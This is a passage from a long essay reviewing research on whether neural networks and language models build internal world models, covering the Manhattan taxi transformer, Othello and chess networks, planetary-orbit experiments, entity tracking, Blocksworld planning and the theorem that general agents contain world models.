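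Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on particular groups of skills. Training only the matching weight matrices changed the weights most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the same number of randomly chosen matrices. Training all the matrices worked best, which is partly to be expected because it adjusts more weights. They compare the models' organisation to that of the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on one another.

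Whole weight matrices are probably too large a unit to settle the matter, because each one in these models holds millions of weights. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for different domains lie side by side in the same layers, and a study of whole matrices would miss such a division. The fine-tuning result is harder to dismiss. It suggests that knowing where a skill is located doesn't necessarily make it easier to improve, although that is one of the practical benefits people hope for from modules.

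### Neurons that two domains share

Neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. Because of superposition, two features can use the same neurons and still be easy to separate. Suppose a physical feature has the direction (1, 1) across two neurons and a social feature has the direction (1, −1). If the physical feature has strength 3 and the social one strength 1, the neurons' values are (4, 2). Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 2), which corresponds to a physical strength of 1 and a social strength of −1, so this ablation damages both features. Subtracting 3 × (1, 1) instead leaves (1, −1), which removes the physical feature without changing the social one.

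These two features use exactly the same neurons, so they fail any test of separability based on neurons, although an experimenter who knew their directions could remove either one alone. Low overlap between neurons can also make features look more separate than they are, because different neurons may write to the same direction in the residual stream. Superposition can hide a module from a study of single units, so the objection mainly weakens negative results, such as the low scores for theory of mind. Han and colleagues found a separation despite superposition, so it is no reason to dismiss their result. Repeating the study with features from sparse autoencoders or transcoders might show a sharper division, or reveal shared features that can't be seen in individual neurons.

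### A module for physics and a model of the physical world

A separable set of neurons for physical reasoning need not contain a model of anything physical. In the task on buoyancy, a hollow rubber duck floats and a heavy iron chain sinks. A model could get these right by associating "hollow" and "rubber" with floating and "heavy" and "iron" with sinking, without representing density or the weight of displaced water. The neurons that distinguish the two versions would then detect such associations. They would still pass every test in the study of 46 tasks, because that study measures which neurons matter, not what they represent. An experimenter could test whether the model uses density by looking for a direction that encodes it, changing that direction while keeping the text the same, and checking whether the model now predicts that the duck sinks.

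The evidence for modules and the evidence for world models therefore come mostly from different networks. Researchers can read and edit the board state inside Othello-GPT, but it was trained on only one game. Networks trained on two versions of Othello represented both boards along nearly the same directions in activation space, which is closer to one shared model than to two modules, although two versions of one game may not count as separate domains. A direct test of the fourth premise would need a single large model that represents the state of two unrelated domains, such as a chess board and the layout of a city. If the two are separate modules, editing the board should change the moves the model predicts but not the routes it gives through the city, and editing the map should do the reverse.

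## Why a model with an accurate internal map can still fail

City layout is also where researchers have tested the fifth premise, coherence, most closely. Their main test case is a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One team judged the model by the routes it produced and concluded that its map of the city was incoherent. Another team examined the same model's internals and found a mostly correct map. The two sets of measurements are compatible, so much of the disagreement is about how reliably a model must use its map before the map counts as coherent.

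### Two routes to the same corner

In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a standard that looks only at a model's outputs. They treat the world as a finite automaton, which is a finite set of states together with a rule that gives the next state for every legal move. Take a street with four intersections, A to D from west to east, on which a taxi can drive in both directions:

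| Intersection | Legal moves | Next intersection |
|---|---|---|
| A | east | B |
| B | east or west | C or A |
| C | east or west | D or B |
| D | west | C |

From A, the routes "east, east, west" and "east, west, east" both end at B, so whatever the taxi can do after one route it can do after the other. B and C are different states, so some sequence of moves must be legal from only one of them. "East, east" is such a sequence, because from C it runs off the end of the street. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, makes this general: two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A model has recovered the automaton if, for every state q and every history s that leads to q,

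continuations the model accepts after s = continuations that are legal from q

A language model gives every token some probability, so "accepts" needs a threshold. Vafa and colleagues normally use 1%.

Checking only the next move is a poor substitute. B and C allow the same next moves, so a model that confused them would pass this check. Vafa and colleagues also imagine a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

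They therefore use two metrics that test longer continuations. The compression metric uses two routes to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The distinction metric uses routes to two different states. A sequence such as "east, east" separates the states if it is valid from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the sequences the model treats this way that truly separate the states.

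The compression metric is strict because a pair fails if any of its 30 continuations contains even one token below the threshold. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of containing such a token, only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the pairs would pass. Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is ad hoc. They also point out that no method can guarantee learning exactly the right set of continuations from examples alone, even for simple formal languages. In their own chess tests, they therefore check only for soundness, meaning that the model never chooses an illegal move.

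### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination and then listed the turns as compass directions. One set of routes consisted of shortest paths between the two points, another of shortest paths with random changes that imitated traffic, and a third of random walks. The researchers trained transformers on each set and analysed the best one for each:

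| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent by the usual tests, though none was perfect, and the percentages for legal turns are rounded. On new pairs of origins and destinations, between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

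To reconstruct the map the routes implied, the researchers generated 6,400 routes and drew the streets each one required. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route left the real map. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers took valid routes and changed turns at random, at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The model's errors are therefore not random, but they could still come from a systematic fault in how the model finds its place on a correct map.

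The researchers also forced detours. With some probability at each turn, they replaced the model's choice with the legal move that it considered least likely, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The shares of valid routes, in per cent, were:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
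| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The models trained on shortest paths fail almost as soon as detours are introduced, while the random-walk model keeps working until the detours become extreme. The evidence against the random-walk model also depends more on the threshold. At 0.01%, its compression score is 0.79 and its distinction scores are 1.00 and 0.97, a much better result than the one in the main table. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001% raises compression to 0.99 but cuts distinction recall to 0.11, because the model then accepts too many illegal moves.

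Vafa and colleagues applied the same metrics to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games, whose board state researchers can read and edit best, also passed the behavioural test. It scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and at least 96% of its games were valid with every kind of detour. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures, and detours on a tenth of its moves left at most 5% of its games valid.

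### What a model learns from a few examples

A year later, the group moved from testing a model's predictions to testing how it learns from new examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reason in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that someone who understands a domain will generalise from a few examples in a way that follows the domain's structure. They call their test an inductive bias probe, after a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. Despite the name, it doesn't read the model's activations.

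To run the test on the four-intersection street, the experimenter would assign 0 or 1 to each intersection at random, fine-tune the model on a small set of routes labelled with the value of the intersection where they end, and record its answers on other routes. The experimenter would then repeat this with new random labels. If the model generalises by location, two routes to B should get the same answer every time, and a route to B and a route to C should get the same answer only about half the time. If routes to B and C nearly always get the same answer, the model treats the two places as one.

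Vafa and colleagues ran almost this experiment on a line of five positions, with standing still as a third move. Every network they trained predicted legal moves perfectly. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 for treating routes to the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### Planets without gravity

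Their best-known experiment concerns planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

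In a larger version with thousands of simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise the model's force predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the task was feasible. Three reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, also mostly did badly on a small version, though the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces.

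*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how the transformer received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, without indicating which bins were neighbours. In the trained model's embeddings, the best linear direction for a coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86, so a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network can hardly calculate a force from distances it represents this inaccurately.

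Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise in the inputs to make the predictions stable. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given a long history of positions, and to compute the force, as Newton did, when given only two. The longer history gave more accurate predictions, so training for prediction alone does not favour Newton's approach.

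This matters for the fifth premise because the inductive bias probe tests for one world model specified by the experimenter. A model can fail the probe and still contain a coherent world model of another kind. But Liu and colleagues haven't shown that the original transformer contained one, since they examined only its embeddings and didn't look for ellipses. Their evidence comes from linear probes without interventions, on a single planet with a fixed strength of gravity.

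### Boards with the same legal moves

A model that doesn't generalise according to the true state may follow a coarser grouping of states. Vafa and colleagues suspected that models trained to predict the next token group together states that allow the same next moves, as B and C do on the example street. They tested this with the inductive bias probe on networks trained on 20 million Othello games. The transformer scored 0.63 for telling apart boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. All five architectures they tested showed the same pattern.

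They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Mamba networks, an alternative to transformers, often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on their predicted boards frequently matched those on the real ones. The researchers conclude that a model often recovers just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

This is compatible with the probes that read 99% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT, because the two methods measure different things. A probe tests whether the board can be read from anywhere in the activations. Fine-tuning on 100 examples shows which features the network uses first, and those may be features for legal moves even if the full board is also there. Another result in the same study suggests that the full board is there. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer identified the player with more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4%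 for one trained from scratch on that task. Features for legal moves alone would hardly explain this advantage.

### Opening the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks. The model has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. To find a direction for each intersection, they averaged the activations from all visits to it and subtracted the overall average. They then classified new activations by the nearest average. At the eighteenth layer, 99.6% of intersections were identified correctly on at least 90% of their visits.

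To test whether the model uses these directions, they made a "teleportation" edit. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, and another intersection, T, is also one move from the destination but requires a different move. The researchers subtracted the direction for X, added the one for T, and checked whether the model now predicted the move that leads from T to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit. Across all the available cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

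A map needs streets as well as intersections, so the researchers also tested whether the model represents streets. They added an intersection's direction to an otherwise averaged prompt, supplied a legal move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In ordinary rides, linear probes predicted where each legal move would lead with 89.2% accuracy, even from intersections left out of the probes' training, compared with 0.03% when the labels were shuffled. The model therefore represents most of the street network, though the evidence is less complete for streets than for intersections.

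The model chooses among the legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular representation of the direction to the destination. A readout of the compass was typically off by 18 degrees. Setting it to a chosen direction made the taxi go roughly that way. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal but reduced the share of rides that reached a distant destination from 94% to 23%. The compass and the knowledge of legal moves are largely separable within a single domain.

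Beckmann and colleagues think the model meets the philosophers' two conditions for structural representation, correspondence and exploitation. The teleportation test supports this for individual intersections. The directions also encode latitude and longitude very accurately, but the researchers say they haven't shown that the model uses that geometry.

### Losing the place on the map

A model with this map can still stray from it because its representation of its position is vulnerable to interference. The directions that represent about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so each is on average only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. This overlap is called superposition.

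Suppose the model represents the taxi's true intersection with the direction (1, 0) and another intersection with (0.6, 0.8). If it encodes the true position with a strength of 10 and noise adds (0, 2), the activation is (10, 2). The reading is 10 for the true intersection and 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 7.6, for the other. If the strength falls to 3 and the noise stays the same, the readings are 3 and 3.4, so the wrong intersection has the higher reading. An intersection with the direction (0, 1), at a right angle to the true one, would read only 2 and would not cause this error.

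The tests that produced the tangled map create these conditions. Origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, the position signal becomes much weaker. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but account for 57% of the cases in which the taxi left the map.

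Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves on these rides by what had gone wrong inside the model. In about a quarter, the most active intersection was a wrong one that partly overlapped with the true one. In another quarter, the true intersection was the most active, but others contributed enough to promote an illegal move. About 16% came late in long rides, when a signal to give up and stop was active. In 29%, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one. Removing the noise from the position code lowered the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the group.

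The failure clearly arises in the position code, but overlap between directions explains only part of it. Beckmann and colleagues describe the 29% as beyond ordinary superposition. These cases make up 49% of the illegal moves under forced detours.

### Why it helps to group similar intersections

The overlap depends on which moves are legal at each intersection. The city has 104 different sets of legal moves, and for 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for intersections with the same set than to the average for any other set. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, since an affordance is an action that a place allows.

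On the four-intersection street, B and C would have similar directions. If the taxi is at C and the model encodes B, going east is still legal. A second move east would run off the end of the street, but by then the model may have corrected its position, because it also uses the positions it encoded over the last several moves. Mistaking A for B would be worse, since west is legal at B and impossible at A. In the taxi model, the harmless errors typically involved an intersection with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. When a harmful error involved an intersection with some of the same legal moves as the true one, the two typically shared only a third of their moves.

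A model that groups states by their legal moves may therefore still represent the full state. The taxi model groups intersections this way, yet it also has internal directions that distinguish nearly every intersection, and the grouping limits the effect of its mistakes. The same might be true of the Othello networks, though nobody has checked whether confusing similar boards limits the effect of their mistakes.

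### How much a stronger signal repairs

If the map is right and only the position signal fails, then supplying the correct position should fix the model's behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction after every move and ran the tests again:

| Test | Unaided | With the position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% | about two thirds |
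| Rides that succeed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | about a quarter |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | about a third |

An accurate map with a weak position signal explains the failures on ordinary long rides well, but it works much less well for detours, where most failures remain. A single fixed edit at one layer may understate what a reliable position signal could do. About a tenth of the detour rides also fail in a different way, by stopping in the wrong place. Still, the model failed on more than a quarter of the rides even though the researchers supplied the taxi's position at every step, so a weak position signal can't be the whole explanation.

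Longer training seems to help more. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes through the data, instead of the original model's one. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, one of these models succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides without help. Teoh and colleagues also trained a version that had to predict its own next internal state, which should reward a consistent map. They reported that success with random detours rose from 85% to 95% and the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With the harsher detours and the original test code, Beckmann and colleagues found smaller gains, from 77.5% to 78.5% and from 0.52 to 0.56.

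The reply also doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest paths. The method that identified 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model identified only 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version. Probes for the streets were right only 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. The maps may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because in a separate test a trained linear probe read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model with 92.3% accuracy, against 53.9% for the averaging method. But teleportation with the probe's directions worked in only about a fifth of cases. For these two models, the original conclusion that the map is incoherent largely holds, although one of them finds the shortest path almost every time.

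Random data also produced the more coherent Othello model, perhaps because purposeful routes and games leave out so many situations. Chess is an exception. Against an opponent that moved at random, Balogh and Jelasity's network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of games, compared with 67% for the one trained on 10 million random games. This may be because a network that plays well wins sooner and so has fewer chances to make an illegal move.

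### Maps that a language model builds from its prompt

General language models can also have a map and fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters a long list of unrelated words, generated by a random walk on a hidden grid. As the list grew, the models' activations for the words came to mirror the grid. The models could continue the walk when they extended the list directly. They did much worse when the list was in a user's message and they had to continue the walk in a separate reply, even though their activations mirrored the grid equally well.

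The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked for the result with a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, so those models were able to learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call a representation like this "inert" because it can be decoded but the model doesn't use it. Leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did better but were still unreliable.

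### What each kind of test misses

A test of outputs can't locate a fault, because a model can make illegal moves either when its map is wrong or when its map is right but it has lost track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's internal representations for 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the metric depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey is. It can also give a bad model too high a score, since two routes can lead to the same wrong continuations. Very early in training, one model scored 0.40 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the map.

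Tests of activations have the opposite weakness. Someone who had seen only the 99.6% for intersections would expect the model to navigate very well, and would not predict that a quarter of rides with extreme detours end in an illegal move. The results also depend on the method. During one model's training, the score on the test that adds an intersection's direction and follows the next move fell from 59% to 32%, while a probe's score for the same streets rose from 72% to 83%.

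Beckmann and colleagues propose studying separately how well a model represents places and connections, tracks its position, recognises legal moves and heads for a goal, instead of asking whether it has a world model. These capacities can develop at different times. After 1% of one training run, the model encoded the complete set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be identified reliably. A finished model can also have some of these capacities and lack others. The two models trained on shortest paths can head for a goal but represent places and connections poorly.

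The proposal describes these models better than a single yes-or-no answer does. But a passenger needs all the capacities to work together, even on an unusual route, and only a behavioural test measures whether they do. The list of capacities also came from a world with a known map and a fixed set of moves, and no such list exists for the situations that ordinary text describes.

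## How far the findings explain general capability

The sixth premise is that these findings hold for large models generally and help to explain what those models can do. Most of the evidence about game boards comes from much smaller networks. Karvonen's chess networks had 25 and 50 million parameters, while today's models have more than a trillion, according to Brown University's April 2026 news release *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*. The difference in training may matter even more than size. A network trained only to predict Othello moves can devote all its capacity to the board, whereas a general-purpose model has to divide its capacity among everything it has learned, and games presumably make up a tiny part of its training text.

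### Following a game or a story

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tests for the same ability in larger models, using a benchmark built from 10 million human chess games. A network reads the moves and, after each one, must output the complete state of the game as 75 labels covering the 64 squares, the player to move, castling rights and the move counters. An answer counts as correct only if every label is right. Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and three recurrent designs, each in sizes from about 3 million to 43 million parameters.

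At the largest size, all four designs got between 99.95% and 99.99% of states right in new human games. In games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, they got 96.6% to 99.0%. In full-length random games, the best model got about 80% right, and one of the largest networks only 61%. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on familiar games even if its procedure for updating the board is faulty.

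These networks are not evidence about general-purpose models, because they never read ordinary text and their training supplied the correct board after every move. They also output the board itself, so a board inside them would not be emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Walker and Lyons did no interventions. For pretrained language models, they point to PGN-to-FEN, a benchmark that Aidan Cooper published in 2025, which gives a model the moves of a game and asks for the exact final position. Scores on such a test go out of date quickly, so a low score from 2025 does not show that newer models would also score low. A high score would not show how a model tracks the board, because a reasoning model can write out the position every few moves and so keep the board partly in its text instead of entirely in its activations.

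Stories are closer to the text that language models usually process. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short narratives in which characters move objects from place to place, then asked language models and 48 people where one of the objects had ended up. When people answered in their own words, their accuracy fell from 87% for one object in one location to 65% for three objects moving among three locations. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level of difficulty.

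Much smaller models also did well when the researchers compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect endings. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. An earlier study by Kim and Schuster had found no such ability in text-only models of up to 175 billion parameters. Their test listed numbered boxes and asked what each one contained. So whether a model seems to keep track of things can depend heavily on the format of the test.

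The comparison with people is a little unfair, because people read the story under a time limit before answering, while a transformer can attend to every word of it as it answers. Asking where an object ended up is also easier than asking what a place contains, because a model might use a shortcut and look for the last place mentioned together with that object. Performance held up when the researchers replaced ordinary objects with invented words, so the models weren't guessing from where such objects usually belong, but this does not rule out the shortcut. Drożdż and Heilbron tested only behaviour, though they cite 2024 work by Prakash and colleagues that identified circuits for entity tracking in language models on a simpler task in which nothing moves.

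### Directions for space and for plausibility

Two other studies of general-purpose models did change activations. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for directions in its activations that correspond to six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. Their accuracy is weak evidence for a world model, because each sentence names the relation and a probe only has to detect a word such as "above".

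If the model's directions combine as real directions do, the vector for "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was only 0.40 in the full activation space but 0.99 within a three-dimensional subspace. They derived that subspace from the directions for the relations, so it probably favours a high score. The model seems to have a component that behaves like ordinary space, but most of the differences between its activations for these sentences lie outside that component.

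The researchers then added one of the directions to the residual stream at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens. But if success depends on how many tokens a phrase has, the edit may be making a word more likely rather than changing the object's position in the model's representation. A more convincing test would be to describe three objects, move one of them with an edit, and ask where another object now is in relation to it.

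The second study, *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), concerns what could happen rather than where things are. Lepori, Hu and colleagues compared sentences about events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday, respectively. They took a model's activation at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted the activation for one category from that for another, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gives a direction along which, for example, impossible events should score higher than improbable ones.

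In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new pairs of sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence, and often much better. According to Brown University, they separated improbable from impossible events about 85% of the time. They also reflected how people disagree. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to three of the directions in Gemma 2 9B, and another to sentence probabilities, to predict the share of people who would call an event possible:

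| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes these events, so the model's activations contain something about plausibility that its output probabilities mostly obscure.

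The evidence that the models use these directions is preliminary, as Lepori and colleagues say. They steered two small models on 30 sentence openings. Gemma 2 2B normally completes "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". Steering with the direction for impossible events produced "video game" and "snake", and steering with the one for inconceivable events produced "smile". Across the openings, the unedited model assigned lower probability to the new endings when the target category was further from probable events. However, this trend may reflect the size of the edits, since almost any large edit makes a model's text stranger and the vectors for more distant categories may be longer.

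Michael Lepori, who led the work, told Brown that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The direction itself shows less than that, because a model could judge an event's plausibility from causal constraints or from associations between words. The study's adversarial pairs rule out the crudest associations. For example, the directions correctly rate research funded by a traveller as more plausible than research funded by a microscope, although "microscope" is more closely associated with research. The researchers suggest using the directions to identify which violations of physics a model treats as impossible, which would test more directly whether it has encoded causal constraints.

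### Plans with more blocks than in training

A model that has learned the rules of a domain should be able to apply them to a larger problem of the same kind. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to solve problems in Blocksworld, where a robot arm must build a given stack of blocks. One version learned from optimal plans, another from random sequences of valid actions, and a third from random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. All three trained on problems with three to five blocks.

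The researchers tested the rules by listing every possible next action partway through a plan and checking whether the model gave all the valid ones a higher probability than any invalid one. They also gave the models larger problems:

| Training plans | Valid actions all ranked first | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
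| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 99% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Optimal | 9% | 100% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The model trained on random plans recovered the rules best by far, as measured by the ranking test, yet it never reached a goal in problems with more blocks. The researchers think this may be because the random plans differed most from the new problems. The model trained on optimal plans failed the ranking test almost completely but did best on the larger problems, though its results varied a lot between training runs. Recovering the rules, as measured by this test, was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for handling a sixth block.

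Linear probes distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in every version, and still did well with six to ten blocks. They were much less successful at identifying which block was on top of which, the main fact about any state in Blocksworld. Few pairs of blocks are stacked at any moment, and this imbalance may partly explain the low scores. Emami and colleagues didn't test whether the models use any of this information, so it is unclear whether the failures on larger problems came from the models' knowledge of the rules or from the way they search for a plan.

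### From capable behaviour to a world model

A more ambitious argument, which needs no probes, is that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, whatever its architecture. The idea is familiar enough that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions it among the many meanings of "world model", noting that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*.

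The theorem makes strong assumptions about the environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that never change. The agent must see the full state and always be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to a depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

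A world model in this setting is a set of estimates, one for each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This is stricter than the map sense of the term, because it covers the effects of actions. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.024.

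The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.35, and the agent must choose between two goals: press a red button and then get at most k openings in 20 pulls, or press a blue button and then get more than k. The chance of at most 6 openings is 42%, so a perfect agent presses blue when k is 6. The chance of at most 7 is 60%, so it presses red when k is 7. The switch at 7 out of 20 gives the probability of 0.35. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the rules of the whole environment.

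The theorem guarantees nothing about agents that fail at some goals, as real agents do. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered the rules with a small average error from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. A second theorem covers agents that are only good at goals they must achieve with their very next step. One cannot infer the probabilities from the choices of such agents, so a world model becomes necessary only with longer goals.

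*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The second extension shows how little the recovered "model" may involve. An optimal agent in that proof makes one informed choice, between the two buttons, and can then move at random until it has pulled the lever often enough, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

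Nobody has shown that the theorem applies to language models. It assumes a world with a small set of fully visible states, unlike the one language models deal with. No experiment has shown that a language model comes close to the best possible success rate on every long goal in some domain. High success on typical goals is not enough, as the taxi model's failures on detours show.

### Why the recovered model need not be a circuit

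Even if a language model met the conditions, the theorem would not support the premises about circuits and modules. Two agents could always make the same choices even if one plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and the other looks up each action in a table with an entry for every history and every goal. The method of Richens and colleagues would recover the same world model from both, because it uses only the agents' choices. The researchers say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

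No real network could store a table covering every possible goal because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A network that handles most of them must therefore reuse the same knowledge for many goals, which is a good reason to expect some shared internal structure. But that structure could be spread over the entire network and mixed with everything else, in which case no one could damage it separately. Unlike the theorem, the 46-task study is evidence about separability.

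Richens and colleagues also argue that when an experimenter edits a network's internal state and the behaviour changes to match, the experimenter has assumed competent behaviour under intervention, which amounts to assuming a causal world model from the start. Inferring a world model from interventions would be circular if experimenters took the matching behaviour for granted, but they test for it, and edits can fail. In Othello, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two. The two approaches also miss different things. An agent with an accurate model and a poor planner would fail the theorem's test of competence, while a probe could still find the model.

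### Representations that a model cannot reuse

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain general ability. Training on many tasks forces an agent to learn how its environment works, and that knowledge could in principle support tasks it never trained on. However, Lepori and colleagues' experiments with words on a hidden grid are the clearest evidence that networks sometimes can't use such knowledge this way. Their models' activations came to mirror the grid, but the models mostly failed to apply a rule such as "two squares down".

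The failure seems to happen as the model moves from one part of the prompt to the next. The layout of the grid was less distinct in the activations for words in the examples of the rule than in those for the same words in the random walk that came before, so the model had partly lost the layout by the time it was needed. Neither longer walks nor worked examples of the whole task solved the problem. On the simplest rule, "one square down", models got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid, which is only somewhat better than the 33% they would get by picking at random among the words that had appeared next to the given one.

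Part of the cause may be the same limit on depth that prevents Othello-GPT from updating its board move by move. If the layout appears only in a model's later layers, the early layers can't use it when they process the next word. Lepori and colleagues speculate that giving earlier layers access to it would help.

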